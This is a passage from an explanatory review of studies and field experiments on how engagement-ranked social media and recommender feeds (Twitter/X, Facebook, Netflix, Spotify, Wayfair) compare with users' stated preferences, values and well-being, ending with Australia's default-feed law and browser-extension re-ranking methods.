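|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all posts | +0.12 |
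| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | **+0.06** |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | **−0.18** |

Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. For hostility to opponents, the shares were 46% and 38%.

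Milli and colleagues expected the posts the algorithm chose to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings by whether people come back. Readers instead reported more of every emotion in the survey, including both happiness and anger.

The last two rows are the most relevant to misalignment. Participants answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no", scored as 1, 0 and −1. If the answers had an SD of 0.8, the overall difference of 0.06 SD would be equivalent to about five in every hundred answers changing from "indifferent" to "yes", and the difference for political posts to about fourteen in every hundred changing from "yes" to "indifferent".

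People spent more time on Twitter with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, but they said they wanted the political posts it selected less than those in the chronological feed. This is good evidence that predicted engagement was a poor guide to which political posts people wanted. It does not show that users would have been better off with a chronological feed, which overall contained slightly fewer of the posts they said they wanted.

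Participants may have misjudged authors' emotions, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the posts' content and found effects in the same direction. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023 and now predicts fifteen, so the size of the effects in 2023 is a poor estimate of their size today.

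### Ranking the same posts by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on stated preference would have contained. For each participant, they ranked the roughly twenty posts from both feeds by the participant's own answers, breaking ties at random, and kept the top ten. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody used the resulting feed.

The feed ranked by what users said they valued contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Twitter's algorithm had shown people more posts from their opponents than the chronological feed did, at 16% of political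 posts compared with 11%.

This result counts against ranking by stated preference mainly if the concern is for society, where people would hear less from the other side. Readers themselves said they did not want those posts, so by that measure the feed served them better. The result also complicates Agan and colleagues' theory that people favour their own group more when they hurry. They found that ranking by stated preference on Facebook reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group. Milli's team found the opposite for political groups, which suggests that people's preference for their own political side is partly deliberate.

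With only three possible answers, ties in the ranking are common. If someone says "yes" to fourteen of twenty posts, four of those are dropped at random to leave a feed of ten. When the researchers broke ties by dropping hostile posts instead, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The change didn't lower the feed's score on the participants' own ratings, because the posts that swapped places were rated the same.

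A real platform would find this harder because it would have to predict users' answers from occasional surveys, whereas the researchers ranked posts using answers they already had. A platform would also have millions of posts to draw on. Half of the twenty posts in the study came from an engagement-based ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose from.

Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies already predict users' survey responses and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. Ranking formulas still rely mainly on engagement, partly because people click far more often than they answer surveys.

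### Comparing X's feed with people's values

Researchers can judge a feed by its users' opinions of single posts or by their general values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used general values in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, with September and October 2024 data from 715 American users of X. They used quotas to match the sample to the population on ethnicity, gender and party.

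The study uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human motivation, which groups 19 basic values into four clusters. "Self-transcendence" includes caring and tolerance, and "self-enhancement" includes achievement and power. "Openness to change" includes independence and novelty, and "conservation" includes tradition, security and obeying rules.

The researchers worked as follows:

1. They surveyed participants to find out how much each person cared about each value.
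2. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each participant followed, along with the participant's algorithmic "For You" feed.
3. A language model, which the researchers had trained on human ratings, scored how strongly each post expressed each value.
4. A statistical model estimated whether expressing a value made a followed account's post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. If it did, the algorithm amplified that value.
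5. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with how common the values were in posts from followed accounts, and then with how much the algorithm amplified them.

The final step uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average correlation with people's values was 0.30 for followed accounts and −0.15 for amplification. This means that if we pick two values at random, the one the user cares about more is also the one that followed accounts express more in roughly 60% of cases, and the one that the algorithm amplifies more in roughly 45%. Both figures would be 50% if the rankings were unrelated to the user's values. The algorithm therefore tilted slightly against people's values.

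The algorithm amplified conservation values most and demoted self-transcendence and self-enhancement. The correlation between users' stated values and amplification was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a pre-registered replication, the correlations were −0.20 and 0.04. The misalignment for Democrats therefore looks fairly reliable, while the algorithm's choices were close to unrelated to Republicans' values.

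Epstein and colleagues appear to compare everyone's values with a single set of amplification estimates. If so, the gap could arise without X treating Democrats differently, because Democrats may care more about the values that the algorithm demotes.

Participants did not perceive much of this tilt. When asked which values they thought the algorithm amplified, Republicans gave answers that correlated with their own values at 0.16, and Democrats gave answers that correlated with theirs at 0.03. A survey that only asked people whether X's feed reflected their values would have missed the tilt. But the labels may also reflect something users don't notice or mind, and the study has no measure of satisfaction that could settle this.

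The audit also covers only part of the feed, because the estimates leave out posts by strangers.

### Replies and the suspected feedback loop

To explain the misalignment, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours. The figures are average correlations between participants' stated values and the values in the posts they reacted to.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
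|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies had little relation to those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but Twitter's published 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, if every other action counted the same as a like, replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total. The weights X published in August 2026 lowered the ratio to ten, which under the same assumption would make replies about 42% of the total.

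The researchers therefore propose a feedback loop in which a Democrat replies to argue with a post that offends her, the algorithm learns that she replies to such posts, and it shows her more of them. Republicans would be less affected because more of the popular material on X already fits their values.

The arithmetic makes the loop plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The study analyzed 961 of participants' own likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, so if the 6.8% refers to these actions, it includes only about 65 replies. The study also did not follow anyone's feed to see whether replying changed it. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein called the study observational and declined to speculate about why the parties differ. X could test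 the loop by ignoring predicted replies for a random group of users and checking whether the values in their feeds changed.

In the table, likes and reposts were far more common than replies and mostly went to posts that matched people's values. This suggests that some accounts of the study go beyond its data, including Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, which says people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. If the proposed loop is right, the problem comes from the weight X gave to replies, which were rare.

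Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, offered some support for this in response to the 404 Media story. He wrote that angry replies had caused people to see more such content and that the company knew it. He said X had since multiplied the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts by fifteen, which had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X has since reduced the problem the audit found. As a former executive, he has reasons to present the fix favourably, but outside researchers could check his claim by repeating the audit.

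### Feeds built from chosen values

If a feed departs from people's values, a platform could try ranking by those values directly. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that does this with posts from a user's own "For You" feed. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values, and each value has a weight between −1 and 1:

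score = sum over all values of (weight of the value × strength of the value in the post)

If someone gives tradition a weight of 1, personal security 0.25 and power −1, a post about a village festival that scores 2 for tradition and 4 for security gets 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 3. A post about a royal dynasty that scores 5 for tradition and 4 for power gets 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1, so the festival post ranks higher. On average, the model's scores were closer to the consensus of human raters than an individual rater's scores were.

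In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The system then ranked posts by each person's top values, one value at a time. Participants saw each result next to X's own ranking, without labels, and said which feed contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 90% of the time for caring but did no better than chance for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others.

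In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders while watching their feed change. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all nineteen. They then tried to pick out the feed built from their settings. They succeeded 63.4% of the time overall and 72.6% if they had moved only one slider. A success rate of 63.4% would result if people knew the answer in about 27% of trials and guessed in the rest. Users who can adjust many values may therefore struggle to tell whether their settings have done anything.

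Participants in both experiments judged whether they could recognise a feed, and earned a bonus for getting every answer right. Neither experiment measured whether people liked the value-ranked feed better or would keep using it, and someone can recognise a feed full of posts about caring but find it dull.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of posts under the two rankings for the 47 people who could move every slider. The correlation was 0.06, which means that the rankings put any two posts in the same order roughly 53% of the time. They conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation probably exaggerates the conflict, because X had already selected all of the posts and left out the ones it predicted would bore the user. Two rankings can look unrelated on posts selected this way even if both would have placed many of the excluded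 posts near the bottom.

The two value studies also seem to disagree about which values X promotes, but their findings can both be true. Jahanbakhsh's team found that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in people's "For You" feeds and attributed this to the pursuit of engagement. The larger audit found that the algorithm boosted conservation values such as tradition and security the most. People may post so much about pleasure and novelty that these values dominate a feed under any ranking. The audit is better evidence about the algorithm because it compares the posts X promoted with those available.

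### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters can ask more simply whether people want algorithmic ranking at all. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a 2026 poll of Americans, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

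Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that the poll shows this pattern because the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. But people who dislike algorithmic feeds may use social media less, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody's opinion changed.

Age probably explains some of the difference between heavy and light users. In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,156 US citizens, conducted in January 2025, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, compared with 16% of older adults. Among the younger group, 43% spent at least five hours a day on social media, compared with 13% of the older group.

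People can also prefer one feed without disliking the other. In its *Social Media Preferences* survey, YouGov asked people to rate each approach separately. 76% said chronological display would be good and 48% said the same of algorithmic display, so at least 24% approved of both.

The polls are hard to reconcile with the Twitter audit, in which people rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall than the chronological ones. People may like chronological order for reasons unrelated to the posts, such as knowing why each one appears or being able to reach the end. Their answers may also reflect their view of algorithms in general, after years of bad publicity. A platform could truthfully cite either kind of study to support its preferred design, because polls measure attitudes to a description of a feed and audits measure reactions to its posts.

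### Problems with stated values

People filling in a values questionnaire may describe the person they hope to be. Even if they answer accurately, they may not want to read about the things they value. A nurse who puts caring first may want comedy after a twelve-hour shift. In the slider experiment, people's settings correlated with their questionnaire answers at only 0.39 on average, which is some evidence that their values were a loose guide to the feed they wanted. The negative correlation in the X audit therefore shows that the algorithm conflicted with people's values, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm showed them posts they didn't want.

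The Twitter audit is less exposed to this problem because it asked about posts like the one on the screen. Participants also gave some unflattering answers. The feed built from those answers removed many of the other side's views, which someone trying to appear high-minded would probably have claimed to welcome. Self-presentation may still have affected the ratings of angry posts, since few people like to admit that they enjoy arguments.

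Even a sincere stated preference can also be a poor guide to how someone will feel. In their experiment with articles, Khambatta and colleagues found that people felt better off after recommendations they enjoyed less. If an audit's only question is "do you want to see this?", people have to decide for themselves whether to answer based on their enjoyment or their longer-term good.

### Chronological order as a standard

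Chronological feeds are easy to define, but they favor accounts that post often. Suppose Marta follows 95 accounts that post once a day and five that post 40 times a day. The five produce about two thirds of her chronological feed, though she may care least about them. An algorithm could improve on that feed just by showing fewer posts from each of the five, and would still be far from the best feed it could offer.

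The algorithm also partly shapes a chronological feed because, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, it can influence whom people follow and what creators write. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike and could hide some of the algorithm's influence. They also weaken the claim, on which the X audit depends, that users deliberately choose the accounts they follow.

Researchers could easily add other comparison sets. A random selection with the same number of posts from each followed account would remove the advantage of frequent posters. A feed ranked by total likes, identical for everyone who follows the same accounts, would help separate the effect of personalisation from that of popularity. If people disliked the political posts in both this feed and the personalised one, the problem would come more from what attracts likes in general than from what the algorithm had learned about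 them.

### Rating a post and living with a feed

Marta might have said "yes" to each of the first five dashcam clips if a researcher had asked her, but she complained about watching thirty-one of them. Ratings of single posts can't show when users have watched too much of something they like, so a feed could score as perfectly aligned in an audit while its users lost sleep because of it.

Posts also affect each other's value. Kim and colleagues asked young adults to design news feeds, and the participants judged each feed as a whole, weighing its balance of perspectives and trading trustworthiness against relevance. Someone may want one post about a war but not ten, yet a survey that covers each post separately would count all ten as wanted. Averaging across posts can also hide the importance of a few. Milli and colleagues point out that people normally scroll past much of their feed, and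 that a few striking posts may account for most of its effect on them. One message about a friend's illness could matter more than the other nineteen posts combined.

Audits could cover some of this by asking about a whole session. Researchers could show people their two feeds side by side and ask which they would rather have had, or ask that evening whether they were glad they had spent the time. But an audit doesn't change the feed people use, so it can't show how they would change if they used a different one for weeks. To measure that, researchers have to assign the feeds, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did for seven weeks in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*.

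## Field experiments that switch personalised ranking on or off

Researchers can measure how personalised ranking affects people over time by replacing it, for a random share of users, with something simpler, such as a chronological feed or a list of bestsellers. They have done this on several social networks, at a furniture retailer and on a podcast app, and Netflix has run a related test. The social media experiments mostly measured political attitudes and the others mostly measured consumption, so they provide less direct evidence about user welfare than one might expect from experiments with millions of participants.

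### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. From late September to late December 2020, they gave a random share of these users a chronological feed, while the rest kept the usual algorithm.

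People with the chronological feed used both platforms less. On Facebook, the control group spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, and the chronological group spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the control group. On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%, or about a ninth less time.

The chronological feed also showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, it showed them less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement over issues, or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

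Meta made emergency changes to its ranking after the election, and Bagchi and colleagues object that these changes reduced the untrustworthy content in the experiment's algorithmic feed below Facebook's usual level. If they are right, the finding that a chronological feed contained more of this content may apply only to a few unusual weeks.

The comparison between the two groups is still valid for that autumn, because both used their feeds over the same period. But the emergency measures may have made the two feeds more alike in the kind of content that people expected to affect attitudes, so the null results are weaker evidence about an ordinary month. Researchers could compare what participants saw before and after each change. It is harder to do the same for attitudes, because a person's views in December may reflect everything they have read since September.

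### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last one.

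Before the study, 76% of the participants (3,759 people) used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% (1,206) used the chronological one. The study randomly assigned people in both groups to one of the two feeds, so it measured the effect of switching the algorithm off in the first group and on in the second.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (SD) | Effect of switching it off (SD) |
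|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| All of these political views combined | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Well-being | −0.03 | −0.01 |

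Only the effects in bold were statistically significant. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 25% considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

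A lack of data does not explain why switching off had no detectable effect. The switching-off experiment had three times as many participants as the switching-on experiment, and its published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 SD for the combined political views. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been about −0.12 SD.

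Engagement and well-being are the outcomes most relevant to misalignment. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement, which is X's own standard of success, but did not detectably improve life satisfaction. The well-being estimate is fairly imprecise, and the same kind of calculation shows that it is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.10 SD to a rise of 0.04 SD. For switching the algorithm off, the range is from a fall of 0.05 SD to a rise of 0.03 SD. Large effects on well-being are therefore unlikely over seven weeks, but small ones could matter across a platform with tens of millions of users.

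The change in political views is harder to classify, because becoming more conservative does not obviously make someone better or worse off, and the survey had no question about whether participants were glad of the change. The change also does not show that X intended it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks that the algorithm promoted whatever political content was most engaging, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative. If he is right, the shift was a side effect of maximising engagement, and the same objective might push users the other way in another country.

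### Why switching off may undo so little

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among people who switched the algorithm on, the likelihood of following conservative political activists rose by 0.18 SD. People who switched it off kept following much the same kinds of accounts, and their chronological feed consisted of posts from those accounts.

Suppose Marta used an algorithmic feed for three years and followed six dashcam channels it recommended. A researcher then switches her to a chronological feed. She still sees dashcam clips every evening, and after seven weeks she sleeps no better. The researcher might conclude that the algorithm had never affected her sleep.

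The argument is easier to check with two quantities. Let *d* be the effect of the posts that the algorithm selects, which lasts only while it is selecting them, and let *f* be the effect of the accounts that a person follows because of it. Then:

effect of switching on = d + f

effect of switching off = −d

On X, the first was 0.124 SD and the second was 0.017, so *d* was close to zero and *f* accounted for almost all of the shift. A study that only switches the algorithm off can't detect *f*, whatever its sample size. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why the Meta experiment found no effect on attitudes.

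The best evidence for this explanation comes from a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of a participant's tabs. By the end of the study, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their *chronological* tab than people who had never left that tab. The two groups' chronological tabs had not differed in this way before the study. The 60% is a rough figure because only 599 people across the two experiments ran the extension at the end.

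The equations also assume that the two groups would respond alike to the same feed, which is less certain. Users had to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and those who had done so were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they accept that less visible traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain some of it.

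Opinions may also last on their own. If a run of posts in 2021 persuaded someone that the war on drugs had failed, switching him to a chronological feed in 2023 would not change his mind back, even if he had never followed anyone new. In a switch-off study, *d* would then look like zero because the opinion itself had lasted. To separate the two explanations, researchers could hide the accounts that some participants had followed because of the algorithm. If those participants' views moved back, that would show that the followed accounts had been sustaining them.

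No participant switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again, so the lasting effect on any one person's views is inferred from two different groups. A third stage of the experiment would have tested it directly. Even so, the results are a good reason not to conclude from the Facebook and Instagram study that algorithms have no effect on political views. That study shows that a few months without the algorithm made little difference to people who had already used it for years.

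### A random feed in India

A chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts a person chose to follow. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), Aarushi Kalra reports a more drastic experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. It involved 8 million users, some of whom received randomly selected posts instead of posts chosen by the algorithm.

Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mostly because people with a strong interest in such posts used the platform less. Someone who viewed 200 posts a day, 20 of them toxic, would see 27% fewer toxic posts if they cut their viewing to 146, even if the share of toxic posts in the feed stayed the same. Users with a strong interest in toxic posts also engaged more with the ones they found, and survey evidence suggests that people moved to other platforms. Their total exposure across platforms may therefore have fallen by much less than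 27%, or not at all.

This experiment counts against the idea that the algorithm creates all of the demand for toxic content, because the users who had been getting the most of it kept looking for it when the algorithm stopped supplying it. But earlier recommendations may have partly created their interest, which is the same problem as with the accounts people follow on X. A few weeks of random posts can't show what these users would have wanted if they had never had a personalised feed.

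It is also unclear whether leaving made them better or worse off. They may have left because the random feed was dull and they had valued the old one. They may equally have been watching on impulse, as in the two-minds model, and found it easier to stop once the posts were less gripping. Moving to another platform fits the first explanation slightly better, though people with a habit also look for substitutes.

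### Sofas and films

The clearest evidence that personalisation helps people comes from shopping. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied an experiment at Wayfair, an online furniture retailer. Some shoppers saw products in a personalised order, and the others all saw the same bestseller ranking. The shoppers with personalised rankings looked at more products and bought more.

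The researchers then fitted a model of how people search to the shoppers' clicks and purchases, and used it to estimate consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus its price and the effort of finding it. Personalised rankings raised consumer surplus substantially, even though Wayfair's algorithm gave some weight to profit.

That is compatible with Schleef's lottery experiment, where people were worse off with an algorithm that factored in the platform's costs than with one designed only to benefit the user. Donnelly and colleagues instead compared Wayfair's algorithm with a bestseller list. A retailer's ranking can be much better for shoppers than a bestseller list and still be worse for them than the best ranking the retailer could offer.

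Consumer surplus is a measure of revealed preference, so it has the weaknesses of that approach. These are less serious for sofas than for videos. People usually think before spending several hundred dollars, and they can return a sofa they regret. Few people would buy sofa after sofa in one evening, whereas they might keep watching videos because each is slightly more gripping than the last.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers. For 60 days between February and April 2025, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got each improvement as Netflix released it. Both groups had personalised recommendations throughout, so the experiment measures the value of better personalisation and can't show what would happen without any.

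Subscribers watched more with the improved recommender and relied more on recommendations. Their viewing shifted from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, while viewing of the most obscure titles hardly changed. Aridor and colleagues suggest that a recommender recommends hits when it has too little data on a viewer's taste, and that better software needs less data to find a good alternative. Obscure titles still have too little data, so the niche fans in Besbes and colleagues' model might have gained little from these improvements.

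All six researchers worked at Netflix, and their case that viewers benefit rests on viewing. They argue that people would watch the newly recommended titles only if they preferred them to doing something else. Their own model allows for an exception. In it, people choose according to:

decision value = true value of the title + a bonus if Netflix recommends it

Suppose that for one tired viewer, going to bed has a value of 0, a blockbuster −0.5 and the best film in the catalogue −0.1. Her decision value for a film is its value plus a bonus of 0.3. An older recommender suggests the blockbuster, which has a decision value of −0.2, so she goes to bed. A more accurate one suggests the best film, which has a decision value of 0.2, so she watches it. Engagement rises, but her welfare is 0.1 lower than if she had gone to bed.

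Whether this is a real loss depends on what the bonus represents. Aridor and colleagues interpret it as a reduction in search effort, which would make the 0.3 a real benefit and leave her 0.2 better off. If the bonus partly reflects the pull of a large picture at the top of the screen, she may not be better off.

### More podcasts of fewer kinds

An experiment at Spotify found that personalised recommendations led people to stream much more podcast content, but from a narrower range. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues analysed data from 852,937 paying subscribers in seventeen countries who had never streamed a podcast on the app. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. In the treatment group, a model chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic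 information. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

Personalised suggestions raised the average number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%. They also reduced the variety of each person's listening, which Holtz and colleagues measured by entropy across thirteen categories such as comedy, news and true crime:

entropy = −sum over all categories of (share of streams × natural logarithm of that share)

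Someone who listens only to comedy has an entropy of 0, while someone who splits their time equally between comedy and news has an entropy of 0.69. Adding more categories in equal shares raises it further.

At the same time, listeners became less like one another. Suppose two people each listen to half comedy and half news, then one switches entirely to comedy and the other entirely to news. Each person's entropy falls to 0 and they no longer have any listening in common, although together they still play as much of each category as before. Researchers have not settled whether recommenders usually have both effects. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment that also found less variety within each person's consumption, and another in which individual variety stayed the same or rose while variety across the whole population fell.

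Less variety doesn't necessarily make a listener worse off. Someone who tries five kinds of podcast to find out what he likes, and discovers that he loves history, may then listen more narrowly and probably enjoy it more. Holtz and colleagues state that they did not assess users' welfare. They cite a study of Spotify listeners in which people with more varied habits were less likely to leave and more likely to start paying. That study was observational, so variety may be a sign of enthusiasm rather than a reason people stay.

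The effects faded quickly after the experiment ended, and people went back to listening about as much as they would have without the personalised suggestions. This is quite different from the result on X, even though the suggestions had also led people to *follow* more podcasts. One reason may be that X keeps putting new posts from followed accounts into the feed, while a listener has to go and find a followed podcast. If so, how long a recommender's influence lasts depends partly on whether the app keeps showing people new content from what they follow.

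### What else the switch changes

The experiments compare personalised ranking with quite different alternatives.

| Platform | Comparison | Main measured effects of more or better personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Chronological feed | More use, no clear change in attitudes |
| X | Chronological feed | More engagement and more conservative views when switched on |
| Indian video platform | Random posts | More use and more exposure to toxic posts |
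| Wayfair | Bestseller list | More purchases and higher consumer surplus |
| Netflix | Older personalised recommender | More viewing, less of it of the biggest hits |
| Spotify | Podcasts popular with similar people | More streams, less variety per person |

Personalisation increased use in every experiment. But not all of them can show the effect of maximising engagement, because the two groups differed in more than the objective, and the Netflix experiment was not mainly about changing the objective.

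On X, for example, the two tabs differed in almost everything that Gauthier and colleagues measured.

| First 100 posts | Chronological tab | Algorithmic tab |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |

The algorithmic tab also added posts by strangers. If someone's views changed after seven weeks, the cause could have been more activist posts, less news, the strangers' posts, or seeing thousands of people apparently agree with each post. Time on the platform changed too. Extra time on X replaces other activities, so an effect on well-being might come from lost sleep or exercise and have little to do with the posts.

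The effects of these changes can also cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed had less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content. If the first change made people 0.05 SD happier and the second made them 0.05 SD more anxious, the experiment would find no net effect, even though reducing only the incivility would make people happier.

Spotify's experiment is better in this respect because both groups saw the same row in the same position with the same number of suggestions, and only the choice of podcasts differed. Researchers can get closer to this on a social feed by keeping the algorithm and changing one property of its output at a time.

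Users and regulators often have to choose between turning personalised ranking on or off, and an on/off experiment measures the overall effect of that choice, which narrower experiments cannot. Someone deciding which tab to open on X gets all the differences between the tabs at once, and does not need to know which one matters.

### Australia's choice of default feed

In September 2026 the Australian government announced a plan to offer that choice nationally, in the Prime Minister's media release *My feed, My Way*. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows recommended content or only the friends and creators they follow. *Australia passes online safety law* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Parliament passed the wider law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November. According to GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts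 the default social feed in users' hands* (2026), a 12-month transition follows, and the government is still consulting on the rules for the feed controls.

The plan does not make chronological feeds the default, though some coverage has said it does. The Nightly's *Social media laws* notes that the draft fell short of what safety advocates and the Greens had wanted, which was a feed without algorithmic recommendations unless users turned them on. Channel 4 News reported in *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) that the campaign behind that demand is now asking Britain for opt-in algorithms.

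GeekRadar points out that the Australian option also doesn't specify how platforms order the posts. That matters because a feed involves at least two decisions: whose posts to include and how to order them.

| | Newest first | Ranked by predicted engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed accounts only** | X's "Following" tab in 2023 | Possible under the Australian plan |
| **Followed accounts and strangers** | Rare | X's "For you" tab |

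Gauthier and colleagues compared the top-left cell of this table with the bottom-right cell. If Australian platforms remove strangers' posts but keep ranking the rest by engagement, they will create a feed that neither the X experiment nor the Meta one tested. In that feed, angry posts from followed accounts could still rise to the top.

Existing users who choose a feed of followed accounts will still follow the accounts that years of recommendations led them to. The switch-off results therefore suggest that their political views will change little in the first months, and give no reason to expect a large improvement in well-being. They will probably use the platforms less. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly found that engagement falls with chronological feeds, even though users say they prefer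 them. He suggests that less scrolling might be good for people, which is plausible, but a fall in engagement does not establish it.

New users might benefit more, because they could build a list of accounts without the algorithm's influence. The best evidence for this is the switch-on experiment, but everyone in it already used X regularly. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that it gives no information about new users. New users also follow almost nobody, so a feed of followed accounts is least useful to them, and some will turn recommendations on just to have something to read.

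Australians will also choose their own feeds, so comparing those who opt out with those who don't would have the same selection problem. Comparing Australia before and after the law would be little better, since many other things will change in a year. If most Australians changed feeds, creators might also post differently, an effect that none of these experiments could measure.

The rollout could provide better evidence if platforms sent the notification to a random half of existing users a few months before the other half. Both groups would be free to choose, and the early notice would be the only systematic difference between them. The effect would be hard to detect, though. If the notice raised the share of people on a followed-accounts feed from 24% to 44%, and switching improved those people's well-being by 0.05 SD, average well-being in the half notified early would rise by only 0.01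 SD. Researchers would need about 157,000 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting that. Few surveys are that large, so researchers would probably have to combine a smaller survey with outcomes that platforms record for everyone, such as how many people are using the app at 2 a.m.

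## Field experiments that re-rank or filter feeds

Researchers can test the effect of one property of a feed by re-ranking it, which means leaving the platform's algorithm running but changing the order or content of its output before the user sees it. Researchers outside the platform usually do this with a browser extension that volunteers install.

### How an extension changes a feed

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers and displays them. An extension can intercept the posts on the way. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, built one for Facebook, X and Reddit that works in five steps:

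1. The extension asks the platform for a first batch of posts, usually about 50.
2. It sends their text to the researchers' server.
3. Software on the server scores each post, for instance for how insulting or compassionate it is.
4. The server puts the posts in a new order. Some versions also remove posts or add others.
5. The extension passes the new list to the page, which displays it like any other feed.

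The platform doesn't have to consent, because the changes happen between the volunteer's browser and the researchers' server. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, considers such work important whatever it finds, because it is independent of the platform.

Routing feeds through the server takes time, and a slower feed might change people's behaviour by itself. The server therefore waited half a second before returning any feed, including those of the control group, whose posts came back in their original order. The total delay was one to two seconds. The researchers introduced it gradually over each person's first two weeks so that fewer people would uninstall the extension.

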